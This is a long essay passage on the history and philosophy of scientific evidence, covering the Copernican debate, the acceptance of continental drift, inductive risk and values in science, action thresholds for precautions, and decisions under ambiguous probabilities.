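A star that looks wider than its yearly shift must be wider than the Earth's orbit. Johannes Kepler, who supported Copernicus, accepted this result. According to Church Life Journal, he thought that every star was larger than the Earth's orbit and that the largest was larger than Saturn's, and he took their size as a sign of God's power. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli replied that this explanation would not satisfy more prudent minds. The error was in the observations, because light spreads out as it passes through a telescope's opening and makes a point look like a small disc. Astronomers began to suspect this only late in the seventeenth century.

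Tycho's own system kept the Earth at rest, with the Moon and Sun going round it and the other planets going round the Sun. It explained the planets' backward motions as neatly as Copernicus's system did, because the relative positions are the same. It also avoided both problems, since it required neither stellar parallax nor giant stars.

In January 1610 Galileo found four moons circling Jupiter, so not everything in the heavens goes round the Earth. Late that year he began to follow the phases of Venus. In Ptolemy's usual arrangement, Venus stays between the Earth and the Sun, so we should only ever see it as a crescent or dark. But Galileo saw it nearly full when it looked smallest, which meant that it passed behind the Sun and therefore circled it.

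The phases of Venus were excellent evidence against Ptolemy's system but no evidence against Tycho's. Suppose an astronomer in 1609 had credences of 0.5 in Ptolemy's system, 0.3 in Tycho's and 0.2 in Copernicus's. The phases rule out Ptolemy's system and are equally likely on the other two, so Bayes's rule raises the credence in Tycho's to 0.6 and in Copernicus's to 0.4, which keeps Tycho's ahead by three to two.

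Lagerros's essay is unreliable on this part of the history. It leaves out the phases of Venus and claims that seventeenth-century observers failed to detect the planet's changing size, which Galileo observed. It also claims that what Galileo took for moons of Jupiter were probably the rings of Saturn. He did see Saturn's rings, as two puzzling companions beside the planet, but the moons of Jupiter were real. Commenters on the essay pointed out most of these mistakes at the time. The mistakes make the case against Ptolemy look much weaker than it was after 1610. They do less damage to the essay's main claim, because telescopic observations did not rule out Tycho's system.

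Galileo also had an answer to the tower argument, which he published in 1632. A stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast because it shares the ship's motion. Opponents then found a subtler objection. If the Earth rotates, the top of a tower moves slightly faster than its base, so a falling stone should land a little to the east, and a cannonball fired north should also drift east. Riccioli and his colleague Francesco Maria Grimaldi described this in 1651, almost two centuries before Gaspard-Gustave de Coriolis, for whom the effect is named. They were right about the physics, and nobody had seen this drift. But a stone dropped from the top of the Leaning Tower would drift less than a centimeter, so the failure to see it was about as weak evidence as the failure to measure ozone loss in the 1970s.

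In 1609 Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and let the planets speed up and slow down. This fitted Tycho's data far better than anything before it. But as a commenter on Lagerros's essay notes, Tycho's followers could have used ellipses too, with Mars following one around the Sun and the Sun following one around the Earth. Kepler's success was therefore strong evidence against circles but weaker evidence against a resting Earth. He also suggested that the Sun drives the planets, which made its central place less arbitrary, but he lacked the physics to show how.

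Around 1615, a well-informed astronomer could reasonably accept Tycho's system or suspend judgment, and had excellent reasons to keep working with Copernicus's. The Catholic Church was wrong to restrict that work. In 1616 it suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected, and the corrections presented the Earth's motion as a device for calculation, so astronomers could use the theory but not defend it as true. Weak evidence is a good reason not to accept a theory, but it doesn't justify stopping other people from arguing for it.

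**Newton and after.** Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity, published in 1687, strengthened the case for a Sun-centered system. They explained the planets' elliptical orbits, the paths of falling stones and much else. They also implied that the Earth does nearly all the moving, because the Sun is so much heavier. No comparable laws supported Tycho's system. Barseghyan and Shaw date the acceptance of a Sun-centered system to the end of the 17th century.

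Direct evidence that the Earth moves came in the 1720s. James Bradley was looking for parallax, but found that stars shift by about 20 arcseconds over the year in a different pattern from the one parallax would produce. This shift, now called aberration, occurs because the Earth's motion changes the direction that starlight seems to come from, just as rain seems to slant towards someone running. Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax in 1838. It was about a third of an arcsecond, far too small for Tycho to have detected with instruments accurate to about 60 arcseconds. By then astronomers had accepted for well over a century that the Earth moves. They had been right not to wait for parallax, because Newton's theory already explained much that theories with a stationary Earth could not.

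### Were the early Copernicans lucky?

Lagerros asks readers whether they would have accepted the Sun-centered theory at the time, and thinks most would not have. He then asks what kind of thinker would have. He insists in the comments that Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Descartes "did something very right", and he wants to know what it was.

One commenter suggests that the Sun-centered universe may have been just one intellectual fashion among many that happened to turn out right, unlike mesmerism (the belief in a healing magnetic fluid). There is some evidence for this. Kepler was drawn to the Sun partly by mystical ideas about the harmony of the universe. Galileo spent about a quarter of his 1632 *Dialogue* arguing, wrongly, that the tides prove the Earth moves.

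Copernicus's followers were only partly lucky. People could recognize in 1543 that his explanation of the planets' backward motions was a real advantage, and this gave his followers a good reason to pursue the theory. Their luck was that some of them also believed it more firmly than the evidence allowed, and it turned out to be largely right about the planets' motion around the sun.

Lagerros draws two practical lessons. The first is that people should check whether a supposedly absurd consequence is absurd, since Tycho was wrong to think vast empty space was. The second is that a good theory may be a reason to distrust some of the data. Both are sound up to a point, but a crank could use either to explain away any objection, and Lagerros admits that he has no rule for when to apply them.

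Lagerros also compares Renaissance astronomy with deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large artificial neural networks. Neither field had a unifying theory, and in both some researchers kept to their methods for decades without encouraging results. Many of deep learning's main techniques date from the twentieth century but produced spectacular results only when computers got fast enough. With enough circles on circles, an astronomer can reproduce almost any path, so a false theory may fit the data very well. He worries that deep learning is so flexible that it could also succeed with the wrong designs and distract people from how intelligence really works.

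The comparison is a fair warning about acceptance, because a good fit from a very flexible method is weak evidence that the method resembles what it describes. The warning matters less for use, since an engineer may need only a network that works, just as navigators needed only good predictions from Ptolemy. The essay's example of researchers who kept going comes from a field where persistence succeeded, and the essay doesn't cover fields where it didn't.

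### Continental drift, 1912 to 1967

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which he called Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces versions of the idea back to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596, but Wegener assembled much more evidence for it.

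*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* describes Wegener's evidence for continental drift. The coasts of Africa and South America match, as do long sequences of rock on either side. The two continents share many fossil plants and animals from before the time he proposed for their separation, and far fewer from after it. Glaciers left debris in South Africa, southern Brazil, India and Australia during a period when northern lands were tropical. If those places had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere while the north was hot.

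Other geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener's strong objection was that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a bridge of that rock could not sink into it. The discovery that radioactivity heats the Earth from within had also cast doubt on the older theory that mountains form because the Earth is cooling and shrinking. The historian Naomi Oreskes concludes that the time was ripe for a new theory, and quotes the geologist Reginald Daly, who complained in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

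Wegener's weak point was the mechanism. He thought that the continents plow through the ocean floor, pushed by a force directed away from the poles and a tidal force. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys easily showed that both were far too weak. Critics also distrusted Wegener's methods. Philip Lake wrote in a 1922 review that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* reprints part of the review.

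At the end of the 1920s Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactivity drove slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and these carried the continents along. This was close to the modern explanation, but nobody could test it at the time.

The philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that geologists were right not to accept drift at this stage, but wrong to dismiss it as unworthy of further work. They judge a young theory by its promise. Drift explained important facts that its rivals explained badly, it had links to other sciences, and it gave researchers a way to work on its main problem. Someone who doubted Wegener's mechanism could study the material under the crust, and Holmes's proposal showed that such work could make progress. They don't claim that every geologist should have taken up drift, and one can see it as a reasonable risk for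 a minority to take.

Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, go further and argue that it was irrational even to reject the theory. They start from a credence of 0.05 and estimate how likely each piece of evidence was with and without drift:

| Evidence in the early 1930s | If continents drift | If they don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
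| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Similar fossils on separate continents | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American data on the balance of the crust | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The ratios multiply to 81. The starting odds are 1 to 19, so the final odds are 81 to 19, and the credence rises to 0.81.

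The result depends almost entirely on treating the first three rows as independent, and they may not be. Fossil plants are also evidence of past climates, glacial debris is part of the rock record, and if Wegener picked his examples selectively, as critics charged, the bias would affect all three rows. If the three rows amount to one piece of evidence, the ratios multiply to 1 and the credence returns to 0.05. If they amount to two, the credence is 0.32. Fano and Macchia also don't give the mechanism objection its own row, because they think Holmes had largely answered it.

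The calculation supports Šešelja and Weber, since a bold theory can be worth pursuing even with a 5 percent chance of being right. But it doesn't show that doubters were irrational. Fano and Macchia themselves fall back on the claim that it was at least rational to pursue drift.

By the 1940s few people took continental drift seriously. Interest revived in the 1950s, when more sensitive instruments let physicists measure the direction of the Earth's past magnetic field in old rocks. Keith Runcorn's group set out to show that the poles had moved rather than the continents. They found that rocks from Europe and North America gave consistently different tracks for the north pole, and that the difference disappeared if the two continents had once been joined, which persuaded Runcorn that the continents had moved. Most geologists didn't know enough about rock magnetism to judge the evidence.

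In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. This removed the main objection to Wegener, because the continents no longer had to plow through anything. Hess's idea also led to new predictions, which Lakatos valued in a theory. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so if the sea floor spreads from a ridge, rocks on both sides should carry matching magnetic stripes. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this prediction in 1963. Lawrence Morley had independently reached the same idea, but two journals turned him down. In April 1966 geologists at a meeting in the United States saw a magnetic profile from the Pacific that was almost perfectly symmetrical, and by the spring of 1967 American opinion was quickly shifting in favor of continental drift.

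### Did the evidence change their minds?

Pellegrini doubts that evidence explains why geologists came to accept continental drift. In his account, geologists followed one of two old styles of thought, fixism and mobilism, which reached well beyond geology. Fixists tended towards creationist ideas, and mobilists saw nature as always evolving. Each side had its own evidence and objections, and drift won acceptance when mobilists took over the important university posts.

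Weber and Šešelja (2020), in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*, reply that geologists never accepted Wegener's theory but instead accepted Hess's, which was better because it avoided the physical objections. They think this is compatible with bias among scientists, as long as reasons connected with the research explain the main developments.

Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, answers that a philosopher can't simply decide that a theory was better and infer that scientists accepted it for that reason. He points out that distinguished scientists rejected drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, two years after Hess's paper appeared. He also cites a survey of geologists from the 1960s and 1970s, in which recent converts and firm opponents knew the new literature about equally well.

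His point about method is good, but his evidence gives little support to his own explanation. The symposium took place before anyone had confirmed the magnetic stripes, so doubt in 1964 was still reasonable. The survey results are also what one would expect if people with different priors had read the same papers, or if many geologists had sensibly trusted the specialists. The timing fits his explanation poorly too, because opinion moved within about a year of the new data, while he dates the mobilists' rise in the universities to around the 1970s. Social factors seem more convincing as an explanation of the earlier neglect, when Wegener was an outsider and working on his theory did little for anyone's career.

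It is harder to say how much harm the neglect of continental drift did. If more people had worked on it in the 1930s, they might have collected useful evidence sooner. But measurements with sensitive magnetometers and surveys of the ocean floor settled the matter, and hardly anyone could have done either before the Second World War.

### Judging doubters by the outcome

Tycho's main objections followed from the best measurements in the world, and Jeffreys was correct that Wegener's forces could not move continents. Regarding them as obstacles because their opponents turned out to be right would be like blaming Dr. Jill for not prescribing the cure. A past doubter is at fault only if he failed to take into account something he knew or could easily have found out.

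Some doubters do fail this test. The American geologist Rollin Chamberlin complained in 1928 that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to forget everything they had learned in the last 70 years and start again. Starting again would have been a burden, but that isn't evidence that the continents stayed put. An astronomer who had seen the phases of Venus and still accepted Ptolemy's arrangement of the planet in 1620 would also have had little excuse.

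Hindsight can also make a bad argument look better than it was. Galileo was right that the Earth moves, but his 1632 argument for it from the tides was bad. It is also easy to blame doubters for the wrong thing. Most geologists of the 1930s had good reasons not to accept continental drift, but those who treated it as crankery had much weaker reasons for thinking it wasn't even worth studying.

### The outsiders who were wrong

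People who defend an unpopular theory like to recall that experts once laughed at Galileo and Wegener. The trouble is that we remember those two because they were right. Suppose that experts dismissed 1,000 theories over some period and that 20 of them were true. Suppose also that textbooks mention all 20, and only 10 of the 980 false ones. Two-thirds of the dismissed theories that a reader has heard of were then true, although the real proportion was 2 percent. (The numbers are made up, and nobody has a full count of dismissed theories.)

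A commenter on Lagerros's essay raises the same worry about character. Great discoveries may tend to come from headstrong people with grand philosophical ideas, but such people may also produce many failures that nobody hears about. To learn whether stubbornness helps, one would have to compare the stubborn people who succeeded with those who didn't.

The comparison may also show some differences between the theories. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus had passed close to the Earth a few thousand years ago and caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea. Like Wegener, he was an outsider whose theory clashed with the physics of his day. But anyone at the time could have seen that Wegener was explaining rocks and fossils that every geologist agreed were there, while Velikovsky was explaining stories that may not record real events. They could also have seen that other people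 could work on the problem of Wegener's mechanism but had no comparable way to deal with Velikovsky's conflict with Newton's laws.

The record of past science can still be relevant to a new theory. Achinstein denies this because he sees no explanatory connection between the failure of old theories and the facts that support a current one. Newman replies convincingly that if the old theories failed because of an unreliable method, and scientists still use it, then the method explains the old failures and would also explain why the current theory is false. Past successes should be relevant in the same way. Wegener's success gives some support to theories that share the features that made his succeed, but having been dismissed isn't one of those features.

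In *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, Oreskes (2008) criticizes a philosopher who praises scientific dissent, partly with continental drift in mind, for overlooking how people have used dissent as a political tool. One of her examples is the campaign against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

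## How much evidence is enough to act

Accepting continental drift a few decades too early would have done little harm. A mistake about whether a drug is safe can kill people, so it seems natural to demand stronger evidence about the drug. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued from cases like this that scientists can't do their job without making ethical judgments. Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

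### Rudner's argument

Other writers had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have the same biases as everyone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found these points too weak. A critic could reply that scientists choose a problem before the science starts, and that a perfect scientist would have no biases. He wanted to show that even the perfect scientist needs values, and he used three premises:

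1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

If all three claims are true, making value judgments is part of a scientist's job. In Rudner's example, people should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

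Rudner's most exact illustration comes from statistics. Researchers who test a chemical on animals usually choose a significance level, often 5 percent. If the chemical has no effect, a test at that level will still report an effect about one time in twenty. A stricter level gives fewer false alarms, but with the same number of animals it also misses more real effects. Researchers can't tell from the data which error is worse. Rudner thought scientists were already making that judgment without noticing, and that they would be more objective if they made it openly.

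### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He agrees that scientists would have to make value judgments to accept hypotheses, and concludes that they shouldn't accept any.

Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine very probably contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability may be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all can't serve both. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the veterinarian would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. The scientist should tell both the probability and let each decide. The problem is worse for a law of nature, because people will rely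 on it for many different purposes.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and must again decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept this hypothesis either. Some of his critics object that she would then have to assign a probability to her probability, and so on forever. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, replies that in a real experiment the series soon ends. Researchers calculate a probability, check the assumptions behind the calculation, estimate how often they misread their samples, and then have no reason to go on.

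Henschen is probably right that there is no endless regress. But researchers who stop checking have judged that the remaining doubts are too small to matter. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) point out in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that an analyst can consider more or fewer possible sources of error and can state a probability more or less precisely, and that each choice has drawbacks. So a weaker version of Rudner's reply still holds. Values can affect a reported probability, but less than they can affect a scientist's declaration that a drug is safe.

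The philosopher Gregor Betz suggests that scientists can qualify their claims until hardly any risk of error remains, for example by saying only that a set of data provides some evidence that a chemical might cause cancer. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, objects that such cautious statements have limited use for policymakers, so scientists must choose between being useful and being safe from error. This objection works well against vague qualifications but is weaker against numerical ranges. An official who hears that the risk is between 5 and 15 percent can still decide on any precaution that is worthwhile at 5 percent.

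Scientists can also describe the choice and let others make it. Henschen takes an example from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which seismologists are 95 percent sure that no major earthquake is coming. They could sound the all-clear, or they could tell residents to leave if the residents think that being at home in an earthquake would be at least twenty times as bad as leaving for nothing. Schurz has in mind the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, after which an Italian court sentenced members of an expert panel to six years in prison for reassuring the public. An appeal court later cleared all but one of them.

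### Deciding what to believe and deciding what to do

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought Jeffrey had given up too much. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960), he argues that scientists do accept hypotheses and can do so without consulting their own preferences. He objects to Rudner's third premise, which seems to assume that accepting a hypothesis means acting on it for some particular purpose. Levi's *On the seriousness of mistakes* (1962) separates problems about what to believe, which are common in physics and genetics, from problems about what to do, such as setting insurance rates.

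Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, applies the distinction to Rudner's drug. A researcher may accept that the drug is safe and still oppose putting it on sale before further tests. If she were dying and had nothing else to try, she would presumably take it herself. She believes the same thing in both situations, but a mistake would do much more harm in the first.

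Even someone who cares only about the truth has to decide how cautious to be. According to Henschen, Levi treats the significance level as a rough measure of that caution, and recommends that when a test fails to find an effect, researchers suspend judgment instead of accepting that there is none. This would have been good advice about the ozone surveys of the 1970s.

Levi's distinction is sound for private belief, but it helps less with public statements, because making one is an action. If a government toxicologist declares a chemical safe, manufacturers and shoppers will rely on that statement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, similarly argues that values are not unavoidable in the way Rudner thought,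 because an ideal scientist could set a standard of evidence while ignoring every consequence outside science. But Dressel holds that the scientist ought to consider those consequences in some cases.

Decisions may be skewed if scientists and policymakers both allow for the social consequences, as *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) points out. Suppose a scientist thinks some harm has a 4 percent chance of happening, and an official will act on anything above 5 percent, a threshold she chose because the harm would be very bad. If the scientist reports 8 percent to be on the safe side, the severity of the harm is counted twice, and the official adopts a measure that the scientist's actual estimate doesn't justify.

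### Choices made while handling the data

Jeffrey's proposal keeps values out of science only if researchers can arrive at a probability without them. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that often they can't, and her main example is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats different doses for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times. They found tumors in these numbers of rats:

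| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The Environmental Protection Agency requested the 1980 reading, and the paper industry requested the one in 1990. By then toxicologists had introduced new categories meant to make the slides easier to classify, but the seven pathologists still disagreed and settled doubtful cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its rules after their report.

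Counting every doubtful growth as a tumor will make dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needlessly strict rules, while counting none may leave the public with too little protection. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because the two higher doses visibly damage the liver. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

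Douglas doesn't think values can count as evidence, so wanting stricter rules is no reason for a pathologist to report a tumor. But when a slide is ambiguous, Douglas thinks the pathologist should consider what would follow from each possible mistake.

The three readings agree more than the totals suggest. In each, the pathologists found significantly more tumors at the two higher doses than in the untreated rats, and no excess at the lowest dose. They disagreed mainly about the size of the effect. At 10 nanograms, the share of rats with tumors exceeded that of the untreated rats by 35 percentage points in the 1980 reading, but by only 16 in the 1990 reading. This gap could greatly change a regulator's estimate of the risk at low doses if the regulator draws a straight line down from the higher ones.

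Henschen, again following Schurz, replies that these early risks contribute to the total risk of error, which scientists can report. They can give one figure that counts every doubtful growth as a tumor and another that counts none. This seems better than asking each pathologist to weigh public health against the costs to industry on her own. Reporting the risk this way works less well when researchers have made dozens of choices about methods and models, because they can't report the result for every combination.

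### A defense of value-free thresholds

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend the view that social values should play no part in setting standards of evidence for scientific claims. They deny that standards set without these values would be arbitrary. For example, particle physicists use a much stricter significance level than psychologists, but the two fields differ in sample size and in the share of tested hypotheses that are likely to be true.

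Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at the 5 percent significance level and detect 80 percent of the true ones. If 100 are true, they will get 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so 36 percent of their findings will be wrong. If 500 are true, they will get 400 correct findings and 25 false ones, so only about 6 percent will be wrong. Researchers in a field where most hypotheses are false therefore have a purely scientific reason to use a stricter threshold.

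Uygun Tunç and Tunç also point out that social scientists test politically opposed hypotheses at the same 5 percent significance level, which would be odd if political values determined it. A shared level lets researchers compare and combine studies. Social values would not make the cutoff any less arbitrary. A researcher who raised the level to 9 percent out of concern for patients would still have no good reason to treat 8.99 percent differently from 9.01. And if researchers can move the level to suit their values, it is unclear what stops them from moving it so far that false hypotheses pass easily. A later version of the paper, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), bases the argument on how reliable a method is in the long run and across many researchers, since no method can guarantee that a single finding is right.

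This is a strong case for fixed standards in research journals, but a less convincing one that scientific aims alone determine the best standard. Two groups of researchers with the same kind of data could disagree about how many missed discoveries are worth accepting to avoid one false discovery. When regulators rely directly on the results, as they did with dioxin, that choice also affects people's health and industry's costs.

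Uygun Tunç and Tunç agree, however, that policymakers may sensibly act on weak evidence when the stakes are high. Jeffrey and Levi also thought that what to do depends on the consequences, so one can work out how much evidence is enough for a protective measure without settling whether science should be free of values.

### The action threshold

The action threshold is the credence above which a protective measure is worth its cost. Let p be the credence that the harm will happen if nobody acts, L the size of the loss, C the cost of the measure and e the share of the loss that it would prevent. The expected losses are:

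Without the measure: p × L

With the measure: C + p × (1 − e) × L

The measure is worth taking when the second figure is smaller. Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves C < p × e × L, and therefore:

p > C ÷ (e × L)

If a measure costs 5 units and fully prevents a possible loss of 100, the threshold for acting is 5 ÷ 100, or 5 percent. If it prevents only half of the loss, the threshold is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent. Someone with a credence of 8 percent in the risk model expects to lose 8 units by doing nothing, 5 with the fully effective measure and 9 with the half-effective one. She should pay for the first measure but not the second, although both cost the same and her credence is the same. If a measure costs more than the loss it could prevent, the threshold is above 100 percent, and the measure isn't justified even if she is certain the risk model is right.

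Dressel derives a more general threshold from the values of four outcomes: acting rightly, acting wrongly, holding back rightly and holding back wrongly. With the costs and losses above, it reduces to the same formula. Schurz's advice about the earthquake also follows from that formula, since a 5 percent risk justifies leaving if the possible loss is at least twenty times the cost of leaving.

The formula also explains Rudner's intuition about the drug. Requiring strong evidence that a drug is safe is the same policy as withholding it on weak evidence that it is dangerous. If it is worth withholding a drug whenever the chance that it is lethal exceeds 5 percent, then one has to be at least 95 percent sure it is safe before selling it.

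### What high stakes change

If the possible loss doubles from 100 to 200 units, the thresholds halve to 2.5 and 5 percent. The credence doesn't change, because nobody has learned anything new about whether the harm will happen. Someone whose credence is 3 percent now has reason to adopt the fully effective measure, though she should still think the harm will probably never occur.

Someone who acts on a risk model because the stakes are higher is only hedging, which doesn't require her to accept the model. Nor is the cost of a remedy a reason to doubt the risk, though people sometimes treat it as one. DuPont's warning about the damage to its industry was relevant to the cost of a ban, and so to the credence needed to justify one, but it was not evidence about what chlorine does to ozone.

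When the possible loss is large enough, the threshold for acting becomes tiny. Jeffrey finds this pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that people should inquire even if they can't be sure that knowledge is possible. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort that a failed inquiry would waste, inquiry makes sense even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Jeffrey adds that this kind of faith is a commitment to act and doesn't require assent to the claim. The arithmetic is correct, but it becomes less useful as the numbers shrink. If a measure costs 5 units and the loss is a million, the threshold is 0.0005 percent, and hardly anyone can tell a credence of that size from one ten times smaller. The calculation must also include any harm that the measure itself might do, which can easily outweigh such a small expected benefit.

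### One model and several measures

Because the threshold depends on the measure, the same model can justify one precaution and fail to justify another on the same day. The choices about CFCs in the 1970s show how. The costs below are invented, and the possible loss is again 100 units. The shares are rounded from each use's actual share of CFC releases, on the assumption that the damage is proportional to the amount released:

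| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sprays | 2 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Ban CFCs in home refrigerators | 3 | 0.01 | 300% |
| Ban all uses | 20 | 1 | 20% |

An official who thinks the theory has a 10 percent chance of being true should ban the sprays and leave everything else alone. These choices are consistent. On these figures, a ban on refrigerators would not be worthwhile even if the theory were certain, so critics would be wrong to say that she would ban them too if she really believed it.

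A measure can also pass its own threshold without being the best choice. At a credence of 30 percent, banning all uses is better than doing nothing, with an expected loss of 20 units instead of 30. But banning only the sprays has an expected loss of 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 17. Going from the spray ban to the full ban costs another 18 units and prevents another 50 units of loss if the risk is real, so it lowers the expected loss only at credences above 18 ÷ 50, or 36 percent. If cheap substitutes brought the cost of the full ban down from 20 units to 8, that figure would fall to 12 percent without any new evidence about the ozone layer.

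## Acting when the probability itself is in dispute

An official who acts when the probability of a harm reaches 5 percent knows what to do if she thinks it is 2 percent or 20 percent. The threshold helps her much less if her experts' models give figures from 0.1 to 8 percent and she has no good reason to prefer one of them. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning that the evidence doesn't fix a single probability. They disagree about whether she should settle on one figure anyway or base her choice on the whole range.

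### Ellsberg's urns

A roulette player knows the odds. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described simple bets that suggest people treat unknown odds differently. In Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, but the mix could be anything from all red to all black. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't care which color they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the first urn whichever color it was.

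No probabilities for the second urn are consistent with both choices. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red suggests that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the second, and preferring it for black suggests the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100 percent. Many people would still choose the first urn for a bet on red if it held only 49 red balls.

In another example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Adding yellow improves both bets equally, yet it reverses their preference. This breaks the rule that people should ignore any outcome that is the same for both options, which the statistician L. J. Savage thought almost everyone would accept. Savage broke the rule himself when Ellsberg tested him.

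There is a good argument that some of these people are making a mistake. Someone who is free to pick the color can do so by tossing a coin, which makes her chance of winning from the second urn exactly 50 percent, whatever it holds. She would be foolish to prefer an urn that gives her 49 percent. But Ellsberg's subjects couldn't choose the color freely. The coin toss also works only because betting on red and betting on black are symmetric. Acting on a risk model and ignoring it are rarely symmetric, so an official can't remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin.

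Ellsberg thought that ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information people have, and on whether it agrees. Ambiguity can therefore be high when there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor with two patients. Every test on the first patient supports a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The second patient's tests contradict one another, and two-thirds is only the doctor's best guess. Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient, though a standard expected-value calculation treats the two alike.

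### Averaging over models

The simplest way to handle several models is to take a weighted average of their probabilities. The earlier measure costs 5 units and fully prevents a loss of 100, so its threshold is 5 percent. If the chance of the harm is 0.1 percent under one model and 8 percent under another, the average with equal weights is 4.05 percent, and the official should not act. She should act if she gives the second model a weight of more than about 62 percent.

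Insurers do something similar with hurricanes. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) reports that one leading modeling firm combines 13 models to predict how often hurricanes will reach land. This uses information from every model and follows Savage's rules. But the average hides how far the models' estimates differ, since two models that both gave 4.05 percent would lead to the same decision.

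A worse problem is that averaging assumes the listed models cover the possibilities. The leading ozone models of 1984 didn't, so an official who averaged them would still have expected only small losses. One remedy is to set aside some weight for the possibility that none of the models is right. Suppose the official reserves 10 percent for this and splits the rest equally among the models. If she thinks the harm would have a 20 percent chance in that case, the average rises to 5.6 percent and she should act. If she thinks it would have a 4 percent chance, the average stays at about 4 percent and she should not. The decision here depends on her guess about something nobody has modeled.

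### When the argument may be flawed

The same difficulty arises with a single model that gives a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving its chance if her argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

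Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it were. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 1 to about 1,000.

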